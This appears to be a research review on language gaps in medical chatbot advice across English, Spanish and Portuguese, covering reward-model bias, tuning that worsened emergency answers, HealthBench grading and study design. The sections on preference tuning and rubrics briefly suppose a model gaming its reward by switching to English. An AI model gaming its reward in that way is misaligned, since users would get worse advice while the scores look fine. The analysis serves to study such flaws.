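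Models tended to score answers more generously in languages with less text online. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model is more lenient when it is less certain what a good answer looks like, but uncertainty explained only part of the effect. Similar leniency may have helped GPT-5.4's Zulu answers outscore its English ones in the HealMed test.

A developer may keep only the answers that score above a fixed cut-off. When every language had the same cut-off, the share of answers kept differed by up to 43 percentage points between the most and least favoured languages. One reward model picked the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs, but a shared cut-off kept 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian answers. The gap between English and Spanish should be smaller, because answers in both languages score low.

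A uniform bonus or penalty for a language would not change referral rates in the tuning formula. If every Spanish answer loses half a point, both candidate answers to a Spanish question lose it, and *d* stays the same. The bias matters if a developer filters answers with a cut-off, or if the model can earn more reward by switching language. To explain a difference in referrals, researchers would need to show that adding the same referral earns more reward in English than in Spanish or Portuguese, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test.

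### Does tuning in English carry over?

*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) gives a rough indication of how much training in English improves a model's scores in other languages. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns from those that score above the group's average. After training in English, scores rose by 6.1 in English, 0.6 in Spanish and 0.4 in Portuguese. The average gain across 18 languages was 2.1.

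Distance from English doesn't seem to explain the small gains, because Japanese gained 4.5 and Bengali 4.4. Spanish and Portuguese may have had less room to improve. The test also didn't measure medical caution, and a simple habit such as adding "see a doctor" might transfer more easily than a skill. *Skill Issue* mentions earlier research in which training in English didn't always improve other languages the most.

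The women's health experiment by Albattra and colleagues is a more direct warning. Labels based on English keywords made a small model miss nearly all the French and Arabic questions that needed a doctor. The cause was faulty labels, not preference pairs, but a reward given only to referrals whose wording resembles English could do similar damage in Spanish or Portuguese.

### Rewards that made emergency answers worse

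Rewards can change emergency advice in ways the developer did not intend. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to answer medical questions better, using scored answers instead of pairs. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and an LLM judge scored them against a rubric written for that question. GRPO then made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers trained seven variants, five with a single judge and two with a pair of judges.

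A test of the results used 3,931 English conversations from HealthBench, which has its own rubrics. The original model scored 0.257 overall, and the seven variants scored between 0.296 and 0.364. Thirteen of the 17 question categories improved in all seven variants, and only the category for clear emergencies got worse in all seven.

| HealthBench category | Conversations | Score before training | Change across the seven variants |
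|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 132 | 0.381 | −0.063 to −0.011 |
| Possible emergency, depending on further details | 168 | 0.290 | +0.069 to +0.182 |
| Not an emergency | 123 | 0.505 | −0.014 to +0.093 |

Every variant improved on average across these three categories, so a single score for emergency questions would have hidden the decline. A model could have become better at saying "go to hospital if you also have chest pain" but worse at telling someone with obvious danger signs to go now.

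The declines are small. With only 132 conversations, each average is uncertain by roughly 0.06 either way, so most of the individual declines could be noise. The fact that all seven variants declined is stronger evidence, but they shared the same starting model, training questions and test conversations, so they aren't seven independent results. The scores also cover everything in the rubrics, so a lower score could mean fewer referrals, but it could equally mean unclear instructions or missing first aid.

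Longer answers may be one cause. Most of the variants wrote much longer answers than the original model, and a long answer can make the instruction to call an ambulance easy to miss. Scores on questions that called for a simple answer also fell in five of the seven variants. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the variant with the largest decline on emergencies wrote the shortest answers of the four single-judge variants with reported lengths.

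Liu and colleagues also give the usual formula with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but they set the penalty's weight, *β*, to zero. Nothing in the reward therefore preserved the original model's good handling of emergencies. They didn't test whether a penalty would have prevented the decline.

All the test prompts were in English, so the experiment shows that rewards can shift emergency behaviour but doesn't show that they cause gaps between languages. The researchers avoided other languages partly because grading in those languages was unreliable. HealthBench's rubrics are in English, and in exploratory checks, English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish answers. Translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the Spanish scores. If a developer used English rubrics as rewards for Spanish questions, the model might learn to answer in English, or in Spanish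 that sounds translated.

The choice of judge also mattered. With the same training rubrics, the five single-judge variants had overall scores from 0.296 to 0.339. When Liu and colleagues examined training answers on which two judges strongly disagreed, GPT-4o-mini had almost always given the higher rating. In one case, it gave nearly full marks to an answer that contradicted an essential criterion. A judge that is stricter about missing referrals in English than in Portuguese could create a gap like the one in the invented example, but Liu and colleagues didn't test for this.

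### Telling the explanations apart

Training data and preference tuning predict different patterns, although both can operate in the same chatbot.

| | If training data is the cause | If preference tuning is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | The gap already exists | There is little or no gap |
| Rare and local facts | Larger gaps than for common facts | No special effect |
| Symptoms understood equally well in each language | Similar advice, unless habits in the text differ | Advice can still differ |
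| Portuguese compared with Spanish | Usually a larger gap, because there is less text | Depends on the preference data |
| What should help | More medical text in the language | More preference data in the language |

The accuracy results mostly support training data as the explanation. Small medical models lose many points in Spanish and Portuguese, while the strongest models, which were presumably trained on far more text, lose almost none on exams. On one set of harder questions, five strong models lost accuracy in Portuguese but hardly any in Spanish, as the amounts of text in each language would suggest.

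The results on caution are harder to attribute. In the MIRA test, four of five models left out less in Chinese than in English, which a shortage of Chinese text would not easily explain. In Wong's headache experiment, the recommended action varied between languages although the severity scores barely did. Preference tuning could cause this by changing which action the model recommends for the same symptoms without changing how it rates their severity, but so could national habits in the training text. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that all 15 chatbots tended towards too much urgency in psychiatric cases. That would fit tuning that rewards caution, but they didn't test the models before tuning.

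The missing experiment would measure one model's referral rate before and after preference tuning, using the same cases each time in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The most important result would be how much the rate changes in each language. In the invented example, tuning raises the rate by 25.7 points in English, 9.2 in Spanish and 4.7 in Portuguese, creating the entire gap between the languages. If the rates already differed before tuning and then changed by similar amounts, tuning would not be the cause.

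The "before" model should already have been trained on sample answers, since a model straight from pretraining may not answer the question at all. Researchers could then repeat the tuning with equal numbers of preference pairs in each of the three languages. If the gap shrank, that would show that the language mix of the pairs is one of its causes. A small version need not be expensive. Liu and colleagues trained their best medical variant in about an hour or less on eight graphics processors, with $4.46 in fees for the judges.

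## How could a study measure the gaps?

A research team could give a chatbot a few hundred patient cases in English, Spanish and Portuguese, state which country each patient is in, and compare the advice with what clinicians in that country recommend. Ruling out other causes of a gap would be harder than collecting the answers, because translators, graders and scoring rules can all create an apparent gap between languages or hide a real one.

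### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench is an obvious starting point because it tests open-ended answers. Hisada and colleagues explain its scoring in their account of the Japanese adaptation, JHealthBench-L. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model writes the next reply. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for every conversation. A criterion carries positive points if a good reply would meet it, and negative points if it describes an error or a danger. An automated grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score for the conversation is:

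points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

The model's overall score is the average across conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Here is an invented rubric for the swollen calf, applied to the three example answers.

| Criterion | Points | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to have the leg examined today | +10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Says a clot is possible | +7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
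| Names danger signs, such as sudden breathlessness | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says a muscle strain is also possible | +3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recommends massaging the leg | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score (points ÷ 25) | | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The ranking is sensible here, but the total mixes caution with information. An answer that met every positive criterion except the first would score 0.60, while a safer answer consisting only of "Have the leg examined today" would score 0.40. A study of medical caution therefore needs separate results for the referral criteria.

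### When grading creates a gap

HealthBench's English rubrics could create or widen a gap in scores between languages. In October 2026 checks, Liu and colleagues found that Spanish answers scored higher under translated rubrics, but they do not report by how much. A fuller test would grade English and Spanish answers with both versions of the rubric. If answers in each language scored higher with the rubric in that language, the language mismatch between answer and rubric would be the cause. If English answers scored higher with both versions, the likely reason would be that they were better or that the grader favored English.

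The largest HealthBench comparison between two languages has the same weakness. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) machine-translated all 5,000 conversations into Japanese and had GPT-4.1 answer them. The model scored 0.446 in Japanese and 0.479 in English.

| GPT-4.1 | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.479 | 0.446 |
| Conversations about emergency referrals | 0.661 | 0.637 |
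| Conversations where the model should ask for more context | 0.377 | 0.329 |
| Accuracy criteria | 0.604 | 0.536 |
| Instruction-following criteria | 0.631 | 0.395 |

The grader, also GPT-4.1, applied the English rubrics to the Japanese replies. Accuracy fell much less than instruction-following, so Hisada and colleagues conclude that the model kept most of its medical knowledge and lost points because good Japanese replies didn't match the wording of the English criteria. That is plausible, but they didn't grade the same replies with Japanese rubrics, so some of the replies may simply have been worse.

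The two overall scores also come from different studies, the English one from the original HealthBench paper and the Japanese one from a single run. The Japanese team skipped the step that limits scores to between 0 and 1. This makes no difference if the limit applies only to the final average, but it would lower the Japanese score if the original study applied the limit to each reply. These differences in procedure could matter because the gap is only 0.033.

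The comparison in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is even harder to interpret. It covered two models' replies to 30 HealthBench conversations in six languages, none of them Spanish or Portuguese. GPT-5.5 graded the English replies. For each of the other languages, two medical experts graded the replies independently, and the researchers averaged their scores.

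| | Grader | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| French | Two experts | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Japanese | Two experts | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Korean | Two experts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Swahili | Two experts | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Yoruba | Two experts | 0.54 | 0.61 |

English came last for both models. Taken literally, the scores mean Gemini gives far better health advice in Swahili than in English, but Yang and colleagues found the opposite for nearly all models on multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.5 probably graded more strictly than the human experts. The researchers cite the variation as evidence that language gaps persist in open-ended answers, but the English scores can't be compared with the others. Even the French and Korean scores come from different pairs of experts, who may have had different standards.

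Using one model to grade every language doesn't solve the problem. *HealMed* compared the grades that an LLM judge and medical experts gave the same 45 answers in each of three languages. The experts gave the Japanese answers an average of 4.68 out of 5 and the Thai ones 3.84, while the judge gave them 3.93 and 3.85. A study would therefore have found a large difference between Japanese and Thai if it relied on the experts, but no meaningful difference if it relied on the judge. Different experts graded the two languages, so the gap between their scores may not reflect a real difference in the answers.

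Rubrics can also contain another country's rules, as in the reproductive-health test from India. Hisada and colleagues measured the effect by grading identical Japanese replies with two Japanese rubrics, one only translated and one adapted to Japan. The verdict changed for 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed between the rubrics, and for 25.5% of those adapted specifically to Japanese healthcare. Some of these changes are noise, since regrading criteria with identical text changed 7.3% of verdicts.

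The adaptation raised average scores by 0.027 and barely changed the ranking of the 18 models. But in the chest-pain conversation, none of the 54 replies met the criterion for calling an ambulance when it required a Brazilian number, while 48 met it when it required the Japanese one. The other six advised an ambulance or emergency department without giving the number. An overall average can therefore seem reliable even when the most important referral in a case is scored wrongly every time.

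More than a third of the problems that physicians corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One criterion deducted eight points for desirable first aid, and another rubric awarded seven points for stopping a medicine and deducted ten for stopping the same one. Even an accurate Spanish translation would preserve these errors.

### Writing the same question in each language

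Before grading any answers, the team needs questions that describe the same patient in each language. There are four common ways to get them.

| Method | What it controls | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The facts stay largely the same | Natural wording, and sometimes a shade of meaning |
| Translation with a back-translation check | Finds missing or altered facts | Still misses unnatural wording and some errors |
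| Parallel writing by native clinicians | Natural wording in each country | Writers may add facts or make symptoms sound worse |
| Real queries | What people actually ask and how they ask it | The cases don't match between languages |

Translation is the cheapest method, but it may inflate the model's scores. *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026), which describes a set of health conversations in Arabic, Chinese, English and Spanish, warns that translated dialogue can sound unnatural and inflate results outside English. A translated message often keeps the structure of the English original, which a model trained mostly on English may handle better than what a Spanish speaker would type. The *HealMed* results give this some support. After experts revised the machine translations, scores for written answers fell in 18 of 24 combinations of language and question set, including a drop of 0.11 points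 out of 5 on one Spanish set. The experts had also revised the reference answers, so the changes to the questions may not fully explain the lower scores.

In a back-translation check, a second translator puts the Spanish message back into English, and someone compares the result with the original. This would probably have caught the missing "my" in the digestive-health question about blood in the stool. It could easily have missed the problem with "anticoagulantes", because a translator may turn that word back into "blood thinners" without noticing that the Spanish is narrower. A model is a poor choice of back-translator because it may also hide errors by silently repairing odd phrases.

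For parallel writing, the team gives clinicians a list of facts. For the calf, the list might include left side, swollen, sore, long flight two days ago, and no breathlessness mentioned. Clinicians in Recife, Porto, Madrid, Mexico City and Houston each write what a patient there would type, and someone else checks each message against the list. Without this check, one clinician could write "hurts a bit" and another "hurts a lot", and the chatbot would be right to answer differently.

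HEALTHDIAL used a similar method, with native speakers, mostly professional translators, turning outlines into natural spoken questions. It produced 1,500 conversations per language in about three months for roughly $16,000 in total, so larger sets of native messages are affordable, though hiring clinicians would cost more. GPT-4o wrote the outlines in English and translated them for the speakers, so some English phrasing may have remained. The study did not include Portuguese, and no health professionals checked the content.

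Real messages include the slang, spelling mistakes and missing details that invented ones tend to lack, but they are hard to compare directly across languages. If a chatbot refers 60% of Spanish speakers and 70% of English speakers, the English speakers may just have had more serious problems. A team could instead extract the facts from real messages sent in all three languages, remove anything that identifies the sender, and have the clinicians write each case in parallel in every language. Using messages from all three languages would also keep the test from covering only problems that Americans ask about.

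A study needs more than one version of each message per language, however the versions are written. In HerHealthEval, Albattra and colleagues wrote each women's health case in six ways: neutral, clinical, everyday, indirect, worried and deliberately vague. Before any extra training, their model gave all six English versions the same risk label in only 64.4% of cases. The vague version lacked relevant details, which may justify some of the differences in labels. Still, if rewording an English message can change the advice, a study with one English and one Spanish wording can't show whether the language or the wording caused a difference in advice.

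### Crossing language with country

The study would vary language and country separately. Each case would appear in English, Spanish and Portuguese, first with no country named and then with the patient in the United States, Mexico, Spain, Brazil or Portugal. This extends Wong's location anchors to more countries and changes one thing at a time, as MIRA's language index does.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
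|---|---|
| English and Spanish, both in the United States | Effect of language |
| Spanish in the United States and in Mexico | Effect of country |
| Spanish with no country and with each country | Which country the chatbot seems to assume |
| Portuguese in Brazil and in Portugal | Effect of country, if the wording is the same |
| Standard and colloquial Spanish, both in Mexico | Effect of wording |

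The comparison between Brazil and Portugal needs extra care because people in the two countries would naturally word the same message differently. The team could pair each country with both the Brazilian and the European wording. It should also add a sentence unrelated to location to some messages, to check whether any extra sentence has the same effect as one about location.

Suppose the team writes 400 cases, 100 at each of the four levels of urgency, from care at home to emergency care. Three languages, six location settings and two wordings make 36 versions of each case, or 14,400 messages in total. If the chatbot answered each message three times, it would write 43,200 answers. A smaller study could leave out unlikely combinations, such as Portuguese in Mexico.

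Clinicians who practise in each country would then set the correct urgency for each case before seeing any chatbot answers. If three clinicians per country judged all 400 cases for five countries, they would make 6,000 judgements, which would take 200 hours at two minutes each. Each case would have one label per country, shared by all its language versions. Albattra and colleagues similarly gave each case in their evaluation set one risk label, based on the English source, and used it for the French and Arabic versions. The keyword labels that ruined one of their models had been assigned to each translation separately.

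Clinicians will disagree about some cases, as they often did in the psychiatric study by Weilnhammer and colleagues. If three clinicians in Spain split between "today" and "this week", the team could accept either answer or report the result separately from the clear cases. Throwing out such cases would be a mistake, because Wong's results suggest that language may matter most when the choice is close.

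The chatbot should answer in its own words, because forcing chatbots to choose a letter changed the triage results in English. Each message should go in a new chat with memory switched off. Any instructions to the model should be in the language of the message, unlike in Wong's experiment, which always gave them in English. The internet connection shouldn't reveal a different country from the one in the message. Since models change often, the team should collect answers in all the languages during the same period and record the exact model version.

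### Checking the graders

Clinicians who are native speakers would read the answers in the original language and record the advised urgency, the place of care, and each hedge, disclaimer, referral and refusal. They should record these separately, because the five-level scale in the Berlin study records only the strongest form of caution in an answer.

The team could test whether the graders are equally strict by having 100 of the chatbot's answers translated into the other two languages and mixing the translations in with the rest. If English-speaking graders judge that 90 of those answers tell the user to get medical care that day, and Spanish-speaking graders judge that 80 do, the graders or the translation caused the difference. The team would have to adjust for it before attributing a similar gap in the untranslated answers to the chatbot.

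Nobody could read all 43,200 answers carefully, so an LLM judge would have to grade most of them. This can be reasonable if clinicians check the judge in each language. In JHealthBench-L, the best of nine graders scored 0.851, where 1 is perfect, for agreement with verdicts that physicians had settled by discussion. Two physicians judging the same criteria separately scored 0.756 against each other. These figures apply only to Japanese. The *HealMed* results show how much a judge's reliability can vary between languages, so a check in Spanish would not prove that the judge works in Portuguese.

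### Separating ability from threshold

If a chatbot sends fewer Spanish speakers to a doctor, it may be worse at recognising danger in Spanish, or it may recognise danger equally well but recommend a visit only when the danger is greater. Better medical training might correct the first problem, while an instruction to refer people more readily might correct the second. To tell them apart, a study needs separate referral rates for urgent and non-urgent cases. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage test for primary care in Nigeria, illustrates why with a program that sends every patient to urgent care, and so never misses an urgent case but gets every non-urgent one wrong.

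Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, turns the two rates into a measure of ability and a measure of threshold. *H*, the hit rate, is the share of urgent cases that the chatbot refers. *F*, the false-alarm rate, is the share of non-urgent cases that it refers. Here "refers" should mean advice to be examined within a day. If it included "see a doctor if it gets worse", nearly every answer would count. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models, gives the standard formulas:

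*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28. *d′* measures how well the chatbot tells urgent cases from non-urgent ones, and it is zero if the chatbot refers both equally often. *c* measures the chatbot's threshold for referral. A negative value means the chatbot tends to refer people, and a positive value means it tends not to.

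The rates below are invented.

| | *H* | *F* | *d′* (ability) | *c* (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Spanish | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| Portuguese | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |

For English, *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.40) is −0.25, which gives a *d′* of 1.53. The chatbot distinguishes urgent from non-urgent cases almost equally well in English and Spanish, but its threshold is higher in Spanish. Spanish speakers get fewer needless referrals, but the chatbot fails to refer twice as many of their urgent cases. Lowering the Spanish threshold to the English level would raise the Spanish rates to about 0.90 and 0.40, as in English.

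In Portuguese, the chatbot misses as many urgent cases as in Spanish and makes as many needless referrals as in English. Lowering the referral threshold would catch more urgent cases but also add needless referrals, so the chatbot needs to get better at recognising danger in Portuguese.

Accuracy alone would hide these differences. With equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent cases, the chatbot is right in 75.0% of English cases and 77.5% of Spanish ones. If three-quarters of the cases were urgent, it would be right in 82.5% and 78.8%, so accuracy would be higher in English even though the chatbot's behaviour had not changed. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes this problem in a test of whether a model can spot unsafe buildings in images. When many of the buildings are unsafe, a model that labels buildings unsafe more readily can score higher without getting any better at telling safe buildings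 from unsafe ones.

*IyawoBench v2.0* uses a simpler index, the share of urgent cases handled correctly minus the share of non-urgent cases handled correctly. In the invented example, it would be 0.30 in English and 0.05 in Spanish, which shows that the chatbot leans more towards referral in English. But the index can't replace a measure of ability, because deciding by coin toss would score zero, which counts as balanced.

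The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because *z* becomes infinite. This could well happen with obvious emergencies. The usual correction, which *FearCaut-Qwen* also uses, adds 0.5 to the number of referrals and 1 to the number of cases. A chatbot that refers 50 out of 50 urgent cases then gets a rate of 50.5/51, or 0.99.

They also assume that urgent cases vary in apparent danger as much as non-urgent ones do. That may be wrong, since urgent cases include both textbook strokes and clots that feel like a pulled muscle. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends a version of the model that lets the two groups vary by different amounts. Fitting this version requires more than one pair of rates, but the four levels of advised urgency would supply three pairs, one for each cutoff: at least a routine appointment, at least an examination within a day, and emergency care.

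The team could have clinicians rate the danger of each case from 0 to 100, rather than split cases into urgent and non-urgent. It would then plot the referral rate against that rating in each language, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* does with its own evidence scores. A steeper curve means the chatbot is better at telling more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, and the threshold is the rating at which the referral rate crosses 50%. If the Spanish curve had the same shape as the English one but lay further to the right, people writing in Spanish would need to be in more danger before the chatbot referred them.

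### How many cases are enough

Wong's first comparison found emergency-room advice in 30% of English runs and 13.3% of Spanish ones. A study should have a good chance of detecting a real gap of that size, and the usual target is 80% power, meaning that it would find the gap four times out of five. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each language is:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

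Here *p*₁ is 0.30, *p*₂ is 0.133 and *p̄* is their average, 0.217. The study would need about 95 independent cases per language. With 30 per language, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the gap.

Wong ran the same headache message 30 times in each language. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), which uses a nearly identical headache, calls each repeated run an "independent API sample". The runs are independent in that the model writes a new answer each time, but they all test the same message. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the model answers that message, but no information about how it responds to chest pain or a swollen calf.

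Statisticians allow for this with a correlation, *ρ*, which measures how similar the answers to the same case tend to be. If a study has *N* cases and runs each one *m* times, its answers are worth about this many independent cases:

*Nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose *ρ* is 0.8, an invented but plausible value if most cases get nearly the same advice every time. One case run 30 times is then worth 1.2 cases, and a million runs would be worth no more than 1.25. Running 95 cases five times each produces 475 answers, which are worth 113 cases, while 475 different cases run once each would be worth 475. A few repeats still help show how often one person would get different advice on a second try, but most of the effort should go into new cases.

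A study needs fewer cases if it uses the same ones in each language, because the team can ignore those that get the same advice in both. McNemar's test, which Albattra and colleagues use for their matched cases, does this. Suppose 20% of cases get emergency-room advice only in English and 3.3% only in Spanish, which again makes a gap of 16.7 points. About 64 cases, each tested in both languages, would then be enough.

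Detecting smaller gaps takes many more cases. Without matching, a study would need about 200 urgent cases per language, plus the non-urgent ones, to detect the invented difference between 90% and 80% of urgent cases referred. The team should also choose its main comparison in advance, because with three languages, six location settings and several kinds of caution, some differences will look significant by chance. There are standard corrections for this. When Yang and colleagues applied one to 4,992 comparisons, only 27 lost their significance, but most of the gaps they tested were much larger than those between English and Spanish.

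### Showing that two languages are equal

Finding no significant difference between two languages doesn't show that chatbots treat them the same. In the hepatitis B comparison, for example, referrals could have differed by as much as 18 points between English and Chinese. To show that any gap is acceptably small, a team can use an equivalence test. The team first chooses a margin, the largest gap it would accept, and then has to show that the true gap is smaller.

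The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. One checks that Spanish is not worse than English by more than the margin, and the other that it is not better by more than the margin. In practice, researchers calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and check that all of it lies within the margin on either side of zero. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −3 to 4 would pass, but one from −2 to 9 would fail, even though it includes zero and the gap would not be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

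Choosing the margin is a medical judgement. A margin of 5 points for urgent cases means accepting that up to five more people in every hundred might miss a referral because of the language they wrote in. A wider margin may be fine for needless referrals, which do less harm. The team should set both margins before collecting any answers, so that it isn't tempted to pick ones the results happen to meet.

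Narrower margins require more cases. If the chatbot's true referral rate for urgent cases is 90% in both languages, a study needs about 620 urgent cases per language to have 80% power to show that the rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. For a margin of 10 points, it needs about 155. Matching the cases would again reduce these numbers.

To support the idea that language changes the threshold but not ability, a study would need to find that the two values of *c* differ significantly and that the two values of *d′* are equivalent. With 100 urgent and 100 non-urgent cases per language, the invented example would pass the first test but probably fail the second. Its estimates of *d′* are almost identical, at 1.53 and 1.52, but the true difference could be nearly 0.6 in either direction, which is larger than the gap between English and Portuguese in the same example.

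### What users do with the answer

A gap in advice doesn't always lead to a gap in care. Suppose a chatbot advises same-day care in 90% of urgent cases in English and 80% in Spanish. If 80% of English readers and 90% of Spanish readers follow that advice, 72% of each group get care in time. Differences in how often readers follow the advice could also widen the gap.

The simplest study would be an experiment with written cases. People in several countries would read a patient's message and a chatbot's answer in their own language, then say what they would do and how soon. Researchers would vary one part of the answer at random, such as whether it says "see a doctor" or "see a doctor today", and give some people no answer at all. They could then calculate *H* and *F* for the readers' decisions as for the chatbot's advice. The experiment would also test whether "puede que sea un coágulo" worries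 a Spanish speaker as much as "it may be a clot" worries an English speaker. Rathi and colleagues found that readers discounted doubt more in Japanese than in English, but nobody has published the same test for Spanish or Portuguese.

In a second experiment, participants would have to get an answer from the chatbot themselves, which is harder than reading a finished one. They would receive the facts of a case, describe it to the chatbot and decide what to do when they were ready. Some would forget to mention the flight, and some chatbots would ask about recent travel. A chatbot that does well with complete messages in all three languages could still do worse in one of them if it asks fewer questions in that language.

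Neither experiment shows what people do when they are ill. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people who have just asked a chatbot about a symptom and contact them a week or two later. They would ask whether each person sought care, where, how long it took and what got in the way. Clinic records could confirm the visits that took place.

Researchers could compare two versions of advice that clinicians consider acceptable, such as "have this examined today" with and without the name and number of a local service. They couldn't ethically assign anyone to advice they believe is unsafe, and everyone with danger signs would get the clearest version. The fairest comparison between languages would be within one city, such as Spanish and English speakers in Houston, because comparing Houston with Madrid would also pick up differences between the health systems, such as a bill in Houston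 and a ten-day wait in Madrid. Even within Houston, researchers would need to account for insurance and income, which could keep a Spanish speaker at home after reading the same advice as an English speaker.
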